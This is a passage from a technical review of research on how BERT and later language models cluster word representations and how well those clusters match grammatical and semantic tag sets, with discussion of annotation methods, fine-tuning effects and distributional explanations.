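Clusters also match WordNet and LIWC categories best in the early layers, where typical clusters contain words for family relations or spatial directions. Parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks and CCG supertags have few matches in the bottom layers and many in the middle and upper layers. Sajjad and colleagues place the peak around layers 8 to 10 of 12. Matches with casing also increase with depth, as expected if casing mostly marks names.

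WordNet, LIWC and semantic tags all describe meaning, but WordNet and LIWC come first, while semantic tags rise together with parts of speech. The pipeline account predicts a different order, with syntax before meaning. Whether the labels depend on context seems to explain the order better. WordNet and LIWC labels do not depend on context, so they suit vectors that have absorbed little of it. Sajjad and colleagues explain the decline of WordNet and LIWC this way, and the explanation fits all six sets.

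Clusters of sentence-initial words follow a different pattern from the other categories. BERT's input vectors explicitly encode position, but they form no clusters of first words. Such clusters appear only in the last layers, where Dalvi and colleagues counted 35. They called this "somewhat unexpected". In RoBERTa and XLNet, the number of clusters matching first words increases layer by layer until shortly before the final layer.

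The models differ most in their final layers. BERT keeps most of its matches with parts of speech and chunks, while XLNet and mBERT lose many of theirs. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that the last layers form clusters that are specific to the training task and that no tag set describes. ALBERT changes little from one layer to the next, probably because all its layers share the same parameters.

### Multilingual, cased and uncased models

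The two multilingual models have the highest overall match, and much of it comes from spelling. Their vocabularies cover many languages, so they contain many short pieces and split English words more often. mBERT split the sample into 13% more pieces than cased BERT did. Suffixes account for 25% of XLM-R's clusters, compared with 1% of cased BERT's. Letter sequences account for up to 48% of a model's clusters.

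Spelling doesn't obviously explain the rest of the difference. Multilingual BERT also matches twice as many part-of-speech tags as cased BERT (26% against 13%) and more than twice as many semantic tags. The order is reversed for LIWC, where at most 65 of multilingual BERT's clusters match in any layer, compared with 186 in uncased BERT. Sajjad and colleagues conjecture that a harder training task makes a model learn more grammar, and that a multilingual model has the harder task.

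Of the two English versions of BERT, the uncased one has slightly more matches with parts of speech (16% against 13%) and semantic tags (9% against 7%). The researchers speculate that the uncased model has to learn more about grammar because it has no capital letters to rely on, while the cased model can use capitals and form more groups based on meaning.

Neither conjecture has much evidence yet. The uncased advantage is two or three points between a single pair of models, with no measure of how much the figures would vary if someone trained the same model twice. The multilingual result may have a simpler explanation, which is that those models split off endings such as *-ly* more often. Adverbs would then share a piece, end up close together and match the adverb tag without the model having any deeper knowledge of grammar. Sajjad and colleagues call for more controlled experiments, for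 example with models that differ in only one respect.

### Evidence from later models

The percentages so far are all for models from 2018–2020. No one appears to have repeated the full comparison, with all the tag sets in fine and coarse versions, on a recent decoder (GPT-type) model, though several studies cover parts of it.

The closest test is the one Hawasly and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7B. They found that 27.5% of its clusters matched part-of-speech tags. This is near the 30% for BERT's last layer, but that could be a coincidence, because the stricter threshold lowers the figure and k-means probably raises it. The base model and its chat version differed little, with the chat version having slightly fewer matches in early layers and slightly more in later ones. The test covered only fine-grained part-of-speech tags, so it can't show how much of the mismatch is due to granularity.

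Results for programming languages are very different. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya et al., 2025) clustered the representations of CodeBERT, a BERT-type model for code, and compared the clusters with the labels that a parser assigns to each token. In the last layer, 328 of 350 clusters (94%) matched a label at the 90% threshold. Only half of the parser's labels had a matching cluster, which suggests that a few very common labels, such as identifiers, account for many of the matches. The share of matches was highest in the early and middle layers and then levelled off or fell, as it also did in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a decoder. The high match rate on code is weak evidence about English, because English word classes are much less rigid.

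Other studies of decoders use different measures. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) identifies recurring patterns of activity in LLaMA-3 without using labels. Some of these patterns correlate with Penn tags, most strongly in earlier layers but also in later ones. The analysis picks the best pattern for each tag, so it shows that some pattern corresponds to possessive nouns, for example, but not what share of all patterns correspond to any tag. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares k-means clusters from many models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with human categories of meaning, which did not include parts of speech. The agreement is well above chance on scores that correct for chance, a correction the 90% rule lacks.

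The most recent results on large models don't use a tag set. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered 100,000 token positions from Wikipedia text in each layer of two models with 8 billion parameters. A language model then labeled each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear.

| Model | Syntactic | Semantic | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% | 45.7% | 9.2% |
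| Qwen3-8B | 53.2% | 39.8% | 7.0% |

The syntactic share stays fairly high through the first half of Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, then shrinks as mixed clusters become more common. The small last column is consistent with the large unmatched share in BERT, because a labeller that has to choose between "syntactic" and "semantic" can call a group of verbs about thinking semantic even though no tag covers it.

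Their method also leaves outliers unassigned. Across the models they studied, a median of only 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster, with about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones. Ward's method and k-means assign every word to a cluster, so some of BERT's unmatched clusters may consist mostly of words that fit nowhere else.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) may help explain why parts of speech match so few clusters. It divides the variation among representations in two small decoders, BabyLM 125M and 350M, into parts that depend on the word itself, its part of speech, and the combination of the two. At the final hidden layer, part of speech accounts for about 7% of the variation, while in the 125M model the word itself accounts for 83%. Clustering by overall distance will therefore mostly reflect differences between words, even if the differences between parts of speech are perfectly regular.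 The share for part of speech roughly doubles, to 14%, when the 125M model converts its last vectors into scores for the next word.

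## What the mixed clusters contain

Most clusters in BERT's last layer match no Penn tag. When a cluster does match one, the tag often describes only part of what the cluster's words have in common. A cluster can relate to a tag set in four ways.

| Relation to the tag set | Definition | Example from BERT | 90% test with Penn tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdivision | The words share one tag, but the cluster holds only a special group of that tag's words | Decimals used as percentages | Passes (CD) |
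| Union | The words have something in common but carry different tags | Country names and their adjectives | Fails |
| Conjunction | The words share several kinds of property at once | Superlatives ending in *-est* | Passes if one of the properties is a tag (here JJS) |
| No relation that people could name | Annotators see nothing that connects the words | 36 of the 279 clusters that people examined | Usually fails, but passes if the words happen to share a tag |

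The mixed clusters are the unions and conjunctions. A cluster's relation to the tags depends on the tag set as well as on the cluster. For example, BERT has a cluster of sea animals that includes *octopus*, *squid*, *crabs* and *oysters*. It is a subdivision of WordNet's class for animals, but a union under the Penn tags, because singular and plural nouns have different tags. Two of the 13 words that Dalvi and colleagues print from this cluster are plural. If plurals make up the same share of the whole cluster, about 15%, they exceed the 10% of exceptions that the rule allows.

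### Clusters inside a single tag

The percentages and sums of money are the clearest subdivision. People labelled the money cluster partly by its context, since its numbers come between a currency symbol and a word ending in *-illion*. Other clusters contain years from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, ice-hockey clubs or characters from *Game of Thrones*.

BERT separates surnames by origin, with different clusters for names from Germany, from the Indian subcontinent, and from Spain and Italy. Each of these clusters can match both the Penn tag for proper nouns and the semantic tag for persons, but neither tag distinguishes names by origin.

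The descriptions of these clusters are approximate. The one labelled "land animal" includes *Leopard* and *Snakes*, but also *Bees*, *Paw* and *Sumatran*. Dalvi and colleagues write that BERT also separates flying animals, though their published list of labels has no such category.

### Clusters that join several tags

Sajjad and colleagues show a cluster that combines geopolitical names with their adjectives, such as *Sweden* and *Swedish*. The cluster doesn't match any single Penn tag, because the Penn tags separate proper nouns from adjectives. It doesn't match a fine semantic tag either, because those separate places (GPE) from origins (GPO). It does match the coarse semantic tag for named entities, which includes both GPE and GPO, but it matches no coarse part-of-speech tag, because that set still separates nouns from adjectives.

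The verbs of thinking match a coarse part of speech, but the label "verb" leaves out their meaning. WordNet has a class for verbs of cognition, and Sajjad and colleagues show a cluster that matches it. The unmatched cluster must therefore contain too many words that WordNet places elsewhere or does not list in that form.

One of BERT's food clusters contains both singular and plural nouns, which have different Penn tags, and words for both food and plants, which have different WordNet tags.

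Words with different tags can also be grouped by form. Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster of compound words that matched none of their categories, and another of words beginning with *un-*. The annotators described the *un-* words as negative but gave them no part of speech. A cluster of hyphenated words with *anti-* and *pro-* has labels for form and polarity, but none for part of speech.

### Clusters with several properties at once

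The words in a conjunction cluster share properties of different kinds. Some of these clusters contain superlative adjectives ending in *-est*, hyphenated adjectives of age ending in *-year-old*, or capitalised first names at the start of a sentence. Sajjad and colleagues report another, whose words end in *-ed* and begin a verb phrase.

A cluster with several labels wasn't necessarily shaped by several properties, because one property often implies another. Every word ending in *-year-old* contains a hyphen and describes an age, so the ending alone accounts for three of the four labels on that cluster. Similarly, more than 30 of the clusters in the published tables have labels for both proper nouns and initial capitals, but nearly all English proper nouns begin with a capital letter.

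To separate two properties, researchers need words that have only one of them. For example, *worst* is a superlative without the *-est* ending, and *forest* has the ending but is not a superlative. If both words fall outside the cluster, the grammar and the spelling both matter. Dalvi and colleagues do not report this check for the superlatives.

The evidence is better for the cluster of first names at the start of a sentence, where both properties appear to affect the grouping. BERT has other clusters of first names whose labels do not mention position, and it has sentence-initial clusters without names, including one for weather disasters, so neither property alone is enough to put a word in this cluster.

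One cluster contains capitalized words that start sentences, including *Attackers*, *Backlash*, *Clashes* and *Armored*, which the annotators labelled as words about demonstrations. The cluster is a conjunction of topic, position and capitalization. It is also a union of several Penn tags, since it includes singular nouns, plural nouns and an adjective, so no single tag is likely to cover 90% of its words.

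Sharma and colleagues also found mixed clusters in models for programming languages. These clusters blend control flow, error handling and the use of identifiers without fitting any one label. Specht and colleagues looked at a property that ordinary tag sets omit, the token that comes next. They used a language model to classify each cluster as best explained by its own tokens, the tokens that follow them, or both. It classified 6.6% of clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.7% in Qwen3-8B as "both", with more such clusters towards the last layers, and none as best explained by the following tokens alone.

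### How people judged the clusters

To find out what BERT's clusters have in common, Dalvi and colleagues chose 279 of the 1,000 last-layer clusters at random and gave them to three annotators. Each annotator saw a cluster as a word cloud, in which more frequent words were larger, along with sentences that contained the words. They answered two questions:

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Would it still be meaningful if it were combined with its sibling, the cluster next to it in the tree of mergers?

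The annotators could answer yes, no or don't know. If they answered yes, they chose a name from a shared list, which started empty, or added a new one. A final step settled their disagreements.

In the final annotations, 243 clusters (87.1%) were judged meaningful and 36 (12.9%) were not. Only about 30% of the last layer's clusters match a Penn tag, so at least 57% appear to be meaningful to people without matching one. At least 37% appear to be meaningful without matching even a coarse part of speech. A low match rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's clusters are disordered.

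The 87.1% may be too high, however. Annotators were told to count a group as meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, syntax or form, and the example in their instructions was a set of two-digit numbers. The paper describes no control in which annotators judged random groups of words, so it is unclear how often they would have found a connection by chance.

The reported agreement between annotators also needs a closer look. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

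κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Dalvi and colleagues report 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, and call both substantial. But their table compares each annotator with the final answer rather than with the other annotators. The final answer depended on the annotators' own answers, so this comparison probably overstates their agreement.

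Each annotator differed from the final answer on about 8% of clusters. If the final answer was always the majority's and nobody answered "don't know", one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two on about a quarter of the clusters. Any two annotators would then have agreed on about 83% of clusters, with a kappa of only about 0.2. Agreement between annotators could have been higher if the final step sometimes overruled the majority.

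The second question applied to 187 clusters with an available sibling, and 142 of them (75.9%) also formed a meaningful group when combined with that sibling. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones combine into a cluster of rock bands. In most cases, then, the boundary between siblings is only one of several reasonable places to divide the words.

Nobody knows why the annotators found nothing in the other 36 clusters. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned relations that people cannot recognise. Some of these clusters may instead be artifacts of Ward's method.

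### Why most of the labels are semantic

The annotators produced 174 different labels, though an appendix gives the total as 183. Of those 174, 152 were semantic, 11 lexical (concerned with the form of a word), 10 morphological and one syntactic. The morphological labels are parts of speech, such as "adverb" and "proper noun", and the syntactic one marks the first word of a sentence.

Several choices in the study favoured the result that BERT organises words by meaning, so these counts are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Annotators had instructions to focus on semantics first, syntax second and other properties last. The sample also lacked closed-class words, whose clusters would be the most likely to need grammatical labels, and it contained many names.

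The count also depends on how finely each kind of label is divided. Of the 152 semantic labels, 29 are for geographical origin and 16 are for sport, whereas a single label for adverbs covers several clusters. In the larger dataset that the researchers later built from these labels, the combination "adverb ending in *-ly*" accounts for more than 93,000 instances, or 9% of the total, and includes no semantic label.

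The count of lexical labels is probably too low as well. The paper lists 11, but its tables use ten others, including the suffix *-est*, the prefix *un-* and upper case. Adding these would nearly double the lexical count, though a large majority of labels would still be semantic.

Specht and colleagues found a very different balance in Llama and Qwen, where about half the clusters were syntactic. Their sample included function words and punctuation, a language model labelled the clusters, and they counted clusters in every layer rather than distinct labels in the last one. Because the methods differ in so many ways, the comparison can't show that newer models rely more on syntax than BERT does. It does make the 152 out of 174 look more like a result of the BERT study's design.

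### The BERT ConceptNet dataset

The annotated clusters contained too few words for some kinds of research, so Dalvi and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to find more. The classifier used a word's last-layer representation to predict which annotated cluster the word belonged to, and its precision on held-out data was 75%.

They then ran the classifier on 2 million new sentences from the same news collection and kept only predictions with an estimated probability of at least 0.97. The resulting dataset, BERT ConceptNet (BCN), has 997,195 labelled word occurrences, an average of 5,731 per label. The number per label varies widely. One cluster of *-ly* adverbs has 75,166 occurrences, and one of fictional characters has 114 occurrences of only five different words.

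The threshold should have raised the precision, but the paper gives no figure for the final dataset. The 75% also doesn't reflect errors on words outside the annotated clusters, because all the test words came from those clusters. Most words in new sentences fall outside them, and the classifier had no "none of the above" category, so only the threshold could keep these words out.

The threshold also makes the dataset selective. At the original sample's rate of 20 words per sentence, 2 million sentences contain about 40 million words, and BCN includes roughly one in 40 of them. It keeps the words that were easiest to classify, so its categories may look more clearly separated than they are in ordinary text. BCN is still a useful source of examples for categories that no tag set contains, such as surnames from one region.

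### Clusters that follow social associations

Some of BERT's clusters reflect associations that seem to come from its training text. One cluster, which the annotators labelled as feminine roles, groups *Moms*, *Mothers*, *Granny* and *Aunt* with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *nanny*. Dalvi and colleagues quote a headline that praises welfare staff for "good housekeeping" after they uncovered an error in disability benefits. The headline contains no reference to women, but BERT's representation of *housekeeping* still falls in this cluster.

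These words also concern family and the home, so gender may not be the only thing that unites them. The paper doesn't report where *father* and *butler* ended up. If they were in this cluster, "household" would describe it better than "feminine", but gender would be the better explanation if both were in a similar cluster of their own.

The clusters of names are more consistent. BERT has groups for Arab, East Asian and Muslim names, among others, and it assigns names to them even when the sentence doesn't indicate a person's background. For example, in a football report that lists "Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev" as booked players, *Musa* falls into a cluster of names from the Arab region. *ConceptX* (2022), a later description of the annotation platform, mentions neighbouring clusters of Hindu and Muslim names as a pair that annotators could merge.

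Dalvi and colleagues argue that clusters that group names by origin raise concerns about fairness when a model makes decisions about people, such as on loan applications. The clusters show that a name's representation reflects its origin, but researchers would have to test separately whether a loan classifier built on BERT would use that information. Checking the clusters against standard tags wouldn't reveal the risk, because each group of names matches the tag for proper nouns.

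### Names written by language models

Annotating part of one layer took three people. In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) instead used ChatGPT to build a dataset of 39,000 named clusters, too many to label by hand.

Human judges found 90.7% of ChatGPT's cluster names acceptable and 75.1% of those accurate, so about 68% of the clusters received an accurate name. The judges considered ChatGPT's name at least as good as the human label in 75.5% of cases. Part of this advantage may be stylistic, because the human labels are terse codes such as "semantic:named-entity:location", while ChatGPT writes readable phrases.

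ChatGPT's mistakes mostly concern the distinctions that matter for mixed clusters. It named a cluster of present-tense verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", describing the source of the text instead of the grammatical form. It also gave topical names to clusters of hyphenated words. These errors favour meaning over form, and so did the instructions to the human annotators. Agreement between ChatGPT's labels and the annotators' labels is therefore weak evidence that meaning holds a cluster together.

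In another case, ChatGPT described clusters of money, percentages and baseball scores all as numerical values. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes such vague labels as a general problem. A model usually names one cluster at a time, so it may choose a label that fits the cluster but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable, and it named 21 of them. ChatGPT may have identified connections that people missed, or it may produce a plausible name for almost any list of words, even if they have nothing in common. Mousi and colleagues didn't test it on random groups of words, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A stricter test would hide some of a cluster's words and check whether someone who knows only the cluster's name can pick them out from words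 in neighbouring clusters.

Later studies suggest that the problem remains. *CLUE* (2026) groups sentences by the type of event they describe and uses a language model to name the clusters. A trained student checked the names of 50 clusters, rated 33 as correct and 11 as wrong, and found that the other six clusters described event types missing from the standard list. The clusters were fairly coherent, averaging 4.06 out of 5, so a model can misname a group even if its members clearly belong together. However, this was one person's judgement.

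Names also become less reliable as the number of clusters grows. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) found that finer groupings of social media posts led to labels that were harder to interpret. It also warns that a model can give the same cluster different names on different runs. Both problems make clusters of word representations difficult to name, because there are 1,000 per layer and many are close neighbours.

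Sharma and colleagues found that accurate labels also depend on context. When they gave GPT-4o only lists of code tokens, it labelled the symbol < as an opening bracket where it marked a constraint on a type. They added examples and clarifications to the prompt, and reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard ones. Their scheme also included the label "Unclear Behavioral Role", which 21 clusters received. Such a label lets the model avoid inventing a name, though the model may not always use it when it should.

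Some researchers now check automatically generated names before relying on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic system that labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. It includes a human study to check that the concepts are "human-meaningful rather than merely LLM-fluent". Specht and colleagues treat the names of their clusters as hypotheses to inspect. For BERT's mixed clusters, this would require checking the words' spelling, position and grammar as well as their topic.

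## Why training to predict words produces mixed clusters

Because BERT and GPT-type models learn without tags, the groups in their representations must come from the text and the training task. The usual distributional explanation is that words in similar contexts require similar predictions, so training gives them similar representations. A word's contexts depend on both its grammar and its meaning, so groups that form this way tend to combine the two.

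In the sentence "The chef chopped the ___ and fried them", *onions*, *carrots* and *mushrooms* all fit the gap. *Quickly* is the wrong part of speech, *onion* has the wrong number, and *ideas* fits the grammar but has the wrong meaning. To fill the gap, a model has to raise the probability of words that are both plural nouns and names of food. Neither the Penn tag for plural nouns nor the WordNet class for food describes this set on its own.

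In simplified form, the model computes a vector h for the gap and compares it with a vector u for every word in its vocabulary:

P(w) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ exp(h · u_v), summed over all words v

The dot product h · u_w measures how well the two vectors line up. If *onions* and *carrots* fit the same gaps, the model must give both words high scores for the same values of h, and it can do this by giving them similar vectors. BERT uses the same table of vectors to score words and to look up the words it reads, so the two words also have similar vectors as input.

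Words with the same tag do not end up with identical vectors, because they make different words likely nearby. For example, *Sweden* makes *Stockholm* more likely, and *France* does the same for *Paris*. This is one reason learned clusters are often finer than tags.

### The distributional idea before language models

The American linguist Zellig Harris advocated describing language by distribution, meaning where its elements occur relative to one another. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) called a set of data structured with respect to a feature if an organised system of statements about that feature can describe the items and their relations. By this definition, language can have several independent structures. Harris listed meaning and distribution as separate candidates, and groupings based on them need not coincide.

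The British linguist J. R. Firth made a related point in 1957 with the line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, argues that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, but only under the method's structuralist assumptions, which not everyone accepts. An early critic of Harris replied that distribution might establish how sentences are built, but not the logical relations between them. *Hot* and *cold*, for example, are opposites but appear in nearly the same contexts, so a method that uses only distribution will tend to group them together.

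Elman (1990) showed what a small neural network could learn from word order alone. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position was different for each word, so the lists contained no information about grammar or meaning. Over six passes through the text, the network learned to predict the next word, reading one word at a time and keeping a copy of its previous internal state.

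The next word is never certain, so Elman compared the network's output with how often each possible word actually followed. The two sets of numbers had an average cosine of 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions. He then averaged the network's internal vectors for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree had these branches:

- **Verbs:** those that need an object, those that take none, and those that can do either.
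- **Animate nouns:** humans, large animals and small animals.
- **Inanimate nouns:** breakable things, foods, and things that could move or break without anyone acting on them.

Grammar and meaning appear in the same tree because both affected which words came next. For instance, the words for large animals formed a group because they tended to appear before verbs such as *chase* and *smash*.

Elman's program built sentences from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", so he had built the semantic categories into the word order. The network recovered them, but the experiment could not show how strongly ordinary English marks such categories.

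Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaging is also a problem. The network's internal state depends partly on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. The averages for words in a category could therefore be similar even if the network had learned little about those words. The BERT studies avoid this problem by clustering individual occurrences.

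Nouns and verbs form the two main branches of Elman's tree, whereas many of BERT's clusters contain words from more than one part of speech. A likely reason is that Elman's sentences all had the order noun, verb and sometimes another noun, so word class was the best predictor of the next word. In news text, topic matters much more for prediction. The property that contributes most to the distances between vectors dominates the clusters.

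### A worked example with four words

Suppose the vectors for *Sweden*, *Swedish*, *France* and *French* are each the sum of two parts, one for word class and one for country. If the two parts lie in perpendicular directions, the squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared distances between their corresponding parts. Let p be the squared distance between the noun and adjective parts, and c the squared distance between the two country parts.

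| Pair | Squared distance | If p = 1 and c = 4 | If p = 4 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sweden*, *Swedish* | p | 1 | 4 |
| *France*, *French* | p | 1 | 4 |
| *Sweden*, *France* | c | 4 | 1 |
| *Swedish*, *French* | c | 4 | 1 |
| *Sweden*, *French* | p + c | 5 | 5 |
| *Swedish*, *France* | p + c | 5 | 5 |

Ward's method first makes the merger that least increases the within-cluster sum of squares, which for single vectors means joining the closest pair. With p = 1 and c = 4, it joins *Sweden* with *Swedish* and then *France* with *French*, and each merger increases the sum by 0.5. This gives one cluster per country. With p = 4 and c = 1, it joins *Sweden* with *France* and *Swedish* with *French*, which gives one cluster per word class.

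Under the 90% rule, both word-class clusters match a Penn tag, but neither country cluster does, because each is half proper nouns and half adjectives. The match rate rises from 0% to 100% only because the share of the variance due to word class rises from 20% to 80%. The vectors contain the same information in both cases, and a probe could recover either property from them.

The number of clusters matters too. Suppose the sample contains many occurrences of each word, packed tightly around the four points. If a researcher asks for four clusters instead of two, each word gets its own cluster, and all four clusters match a tag even with p = 1 and c = 4. The same vectors can thus yield either kind of mixed cluster, unions of nouns and adjectives when there are two clusters or conjunctions of country and word class when there are four.

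BERT's cluster of place names and their adjectives is what one would expect if country matters more than word class for these words. This may be because a country affects the probability of many words throughout a sentence, while the difference between a noun and an adjective mostly affects the words next to it. No one seems to have measured p and c for these words in BERT, so this is only a plausible account. *Everyone Was Right* attributes only a small share of variation to part of speech, which fits this account.

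Real representations also contain far more than the two properties in the example, and the properties may interact. For instance, the difference between two countries may be larger for nouns than for adjectives. Even so, clustering by overall distance shows the properties that contribute most to that distance, and it can miss a property that the model represents consistently but with little variance. A model may therefore distinguish adjectives even if no cluster matches the tag for adjectives.

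### How spelling and capital letters produce clusters

Some clusters depend on spelling, and the distributional explanation does not account for all of them. Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. attribute the clusters with shared letter sequences to subword splitting.

Suppose two words each consist of two pieces and share one of them. If each word's vector is the average of its pieces' vectors, the words have the vectors (s + a)/2 and (s + b)/2, where s is the vector of the shared piece and a and b are the vectors of the others. Subtracting one from the other cancels s and leaves (a − b)/2, so the squared distance between the words is a quarter of the squared distance between a and b. If the words had no piece in common and all the pieces were equally far apart, the squared distance would be twice as large.

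This effect is strongest in the table of context-free vectors, where words can cluster just because they share a random string such as *ome*. Later layers add information from the sentence, so the shared string matters less.

Newer models have larger vocabularies, but they still split words. *From Tokens to Thoughts* reports the average number of pieces per item for about a thousand everyday items, some of them longer than one word. BERT, with a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, averages 1.65 pieces per item. Llama averages 2.19 with a vocabulary of 128,000, and Gemma averages 1.65 with 256,000. The number of pieces did not correlate with how well a model's clusters agreed with human categories, so splitting does not seem to distort every comparison.

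Clusters of words with shared casing become more common in the deeper layers of a model. In a cased model, *Clashes* and *clashes* are different strings and start from different vectors, but if this difference in the input caused the grouping, such clusters should be most common in the lowest layers.

Usage explains the grouping of capitalized words better than spelling does. English capitals mostly mark names and the beginnings of sentences. Both have typical contexts, so a model trained to predict words is likely to group capitalized words together whether or not its input includes the capitals.

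### What happens when the training task changes

If clusters reflect what a model needs for its training task, a different task should produce different clusters. Durrani and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models, which means training already trained models further on a specific task. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original version, using the same text and clustering settings for both.

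In the original BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part-of-speech tag. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging raised that figure to almost 84%, with most of the change in the top six layers. Fine-tuning the model to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative lowered the share of matching clusters in the final layers to below 5%.

The other tag sets also lost matches after sentiment training. The table shows the percentage of clusters that matched each set across all layers.

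| Tag set | BERT, original | BERT, sentiment | XLM-R, original | XLM-R, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 17.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| Semantic tags | 23.5 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 18.0 |
| Phrase chunks | 27.3 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| CCG supertags | 20.6 | 15.1 | 17.9 | 15.2 |

In the original BERT, phrase chunks match more clusters here than parts of speech do, whereas parts of speech matched the most in the studies of news text. Durrani and colleagues clustered the task's own text and used a different threshold and number of clusters. Even the ranking of the tag sets therefore depends on the set-up, so the safest comparison is between the two versions of the same model.

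The losses are modest on average because the lower layers changed less. Many clusters in the lower layers of the fine-tuned BERT and XLM-R still matched clusters in the original models, but this overlap vanished towards the top. ALBERT changed much more. Its match with semantic tags fell from 27.3% to 5.3%, and only its first two or three layers still resembled the original. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to ALBERT's shared parameters, which prevent it from adapting its upper layers to a new task without altering the lower ones.

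*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports similar last-layer match rates after training on tagging, with 87% for BERT, 83% for RoBERTa and 86% for XLM-R. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% for the original BERT, because the text and the number of clusters differed. But Durrani and colleagues found a change of similar size in a controlled comparison.

Some of the remaining clusters combined *Sweden* with *Swedish*. In the four-word example, training on tagging increases p, the distance between word classes. But p only has to be large enough to tell nouns from adjectives, and it doesn't have to exceed c. A model can therefore tag both words correctly and still keep them in one cluster.

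#### Clusters organised by sentiment

Sentiment training also created new groups. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive reviews, and negative if at least 95% came from negative ones. The original models had only neutral clusters. After fine-tuning, polarised clusters appeared in the final layers of BERT and XLM-R, and from the third layer onwards in ALBERT. They also appeared after training on hate speech detection, but not after training to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. This makes sense because the answer to that task depends on how two sentences relate, not on the words of either one.

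A decoder can show similar groups without fine-tuning on the task. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* includes Llama-2-chat, which was only prompted to classify film reviews. In its last layer, 67% of clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one polarity, compared with 78% in a fine-tuned BERT and 95% in a fine-tuned RoBERTa. This is the result we would expect from the explanation, because a model that has to answer with a word like "positive" needs to represent sentiment to predict that word. The evidence would be stronger if Llama had also been given the same reviews without the question.

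These clusters also appear to affect the model's answers. The same researchers took the fine-tuned RoBERTa's vector for a whole review and subtracted the average vector of the cluster most relevant to the prediction. This reversed 44% of the sentiment predictions, while subtracting random vectors of the same length reversed only 0.14%. Subtracting the cluster average reversed only 9% of predictions about logical relations between sentences.

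These experiments strongly support the claim that the training task shapes the clusters. They are less direct evidence that word prediction produces mixed clusters because a word's context depends on both its grammar and its meaning. To test that explanation, researchers could train identical models from scratch on artificial texts, varying how much each word's neighbours depend on its grammar and on its meaning. If the explanation is right, the clusters should shift towards whichever has more influence on the neighbours.

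### Compression and human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* provides more direct evidence about word prediction, although it mainly examines whether models form categories of meaning as people do. It covers more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Its human data come from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people judged how well items fit categories such as furniture or birds. Together, the three studies contain 1,049 items in 34 categories.

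The researchers grouped each model's vectors with k-means and compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 with context-free vectors and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT's large version reached 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from the words around it, scored nearly as high as the best layers of recent models. Evidently, information about which words occur together is enough to produce many human categories.

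The study also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Agreement with the human categories rose from almost zero at step 1,000 to about 0.45 by step 100,000, then improved slowly until step 557,000. In that later phase, the layer with the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. OLMo was trained only to predict the next word, so the categories must have come from that task.

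The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the vector for *robin* was also closer to the vector for *bird*. With context-free vectors, the rank correlation between closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders. The correlations were even lower in the layers that separated the categories best. One possible reason is that the distance between two words' vectors reflects everything the vectors contain, including word frequency and usual position in a sentence, and not just how well a word fits a category.

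The paper's most striking claim is that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the expense of detail. It scores a set of clusters by adding two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about the item's identity. It is lowest when all items are in one cluster. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and its cluster's centroid, and it is lowest when each item has its own cluster. The factor β, which the researchers set to 1, controls the balance between the two. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that models favour statistical compression, while human categories serve purposes such as flexible reasoning.

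The four-word example shows a problem with this comparison. Let p = 1 and c = 4. Two clusters of two words each have a complexity of 1 bit, however the words are paired. Grouping by country gives a distortion of 0.25, so L = 1.25. Grouping by word class gives a distortion of 1, so L = 2. A linguist who sorts the words into nouns and adjectives would score worse, but only because the vectors happen to place countries farther apart than word classes. With p = 4 and c = 1, the scores would be reversed.

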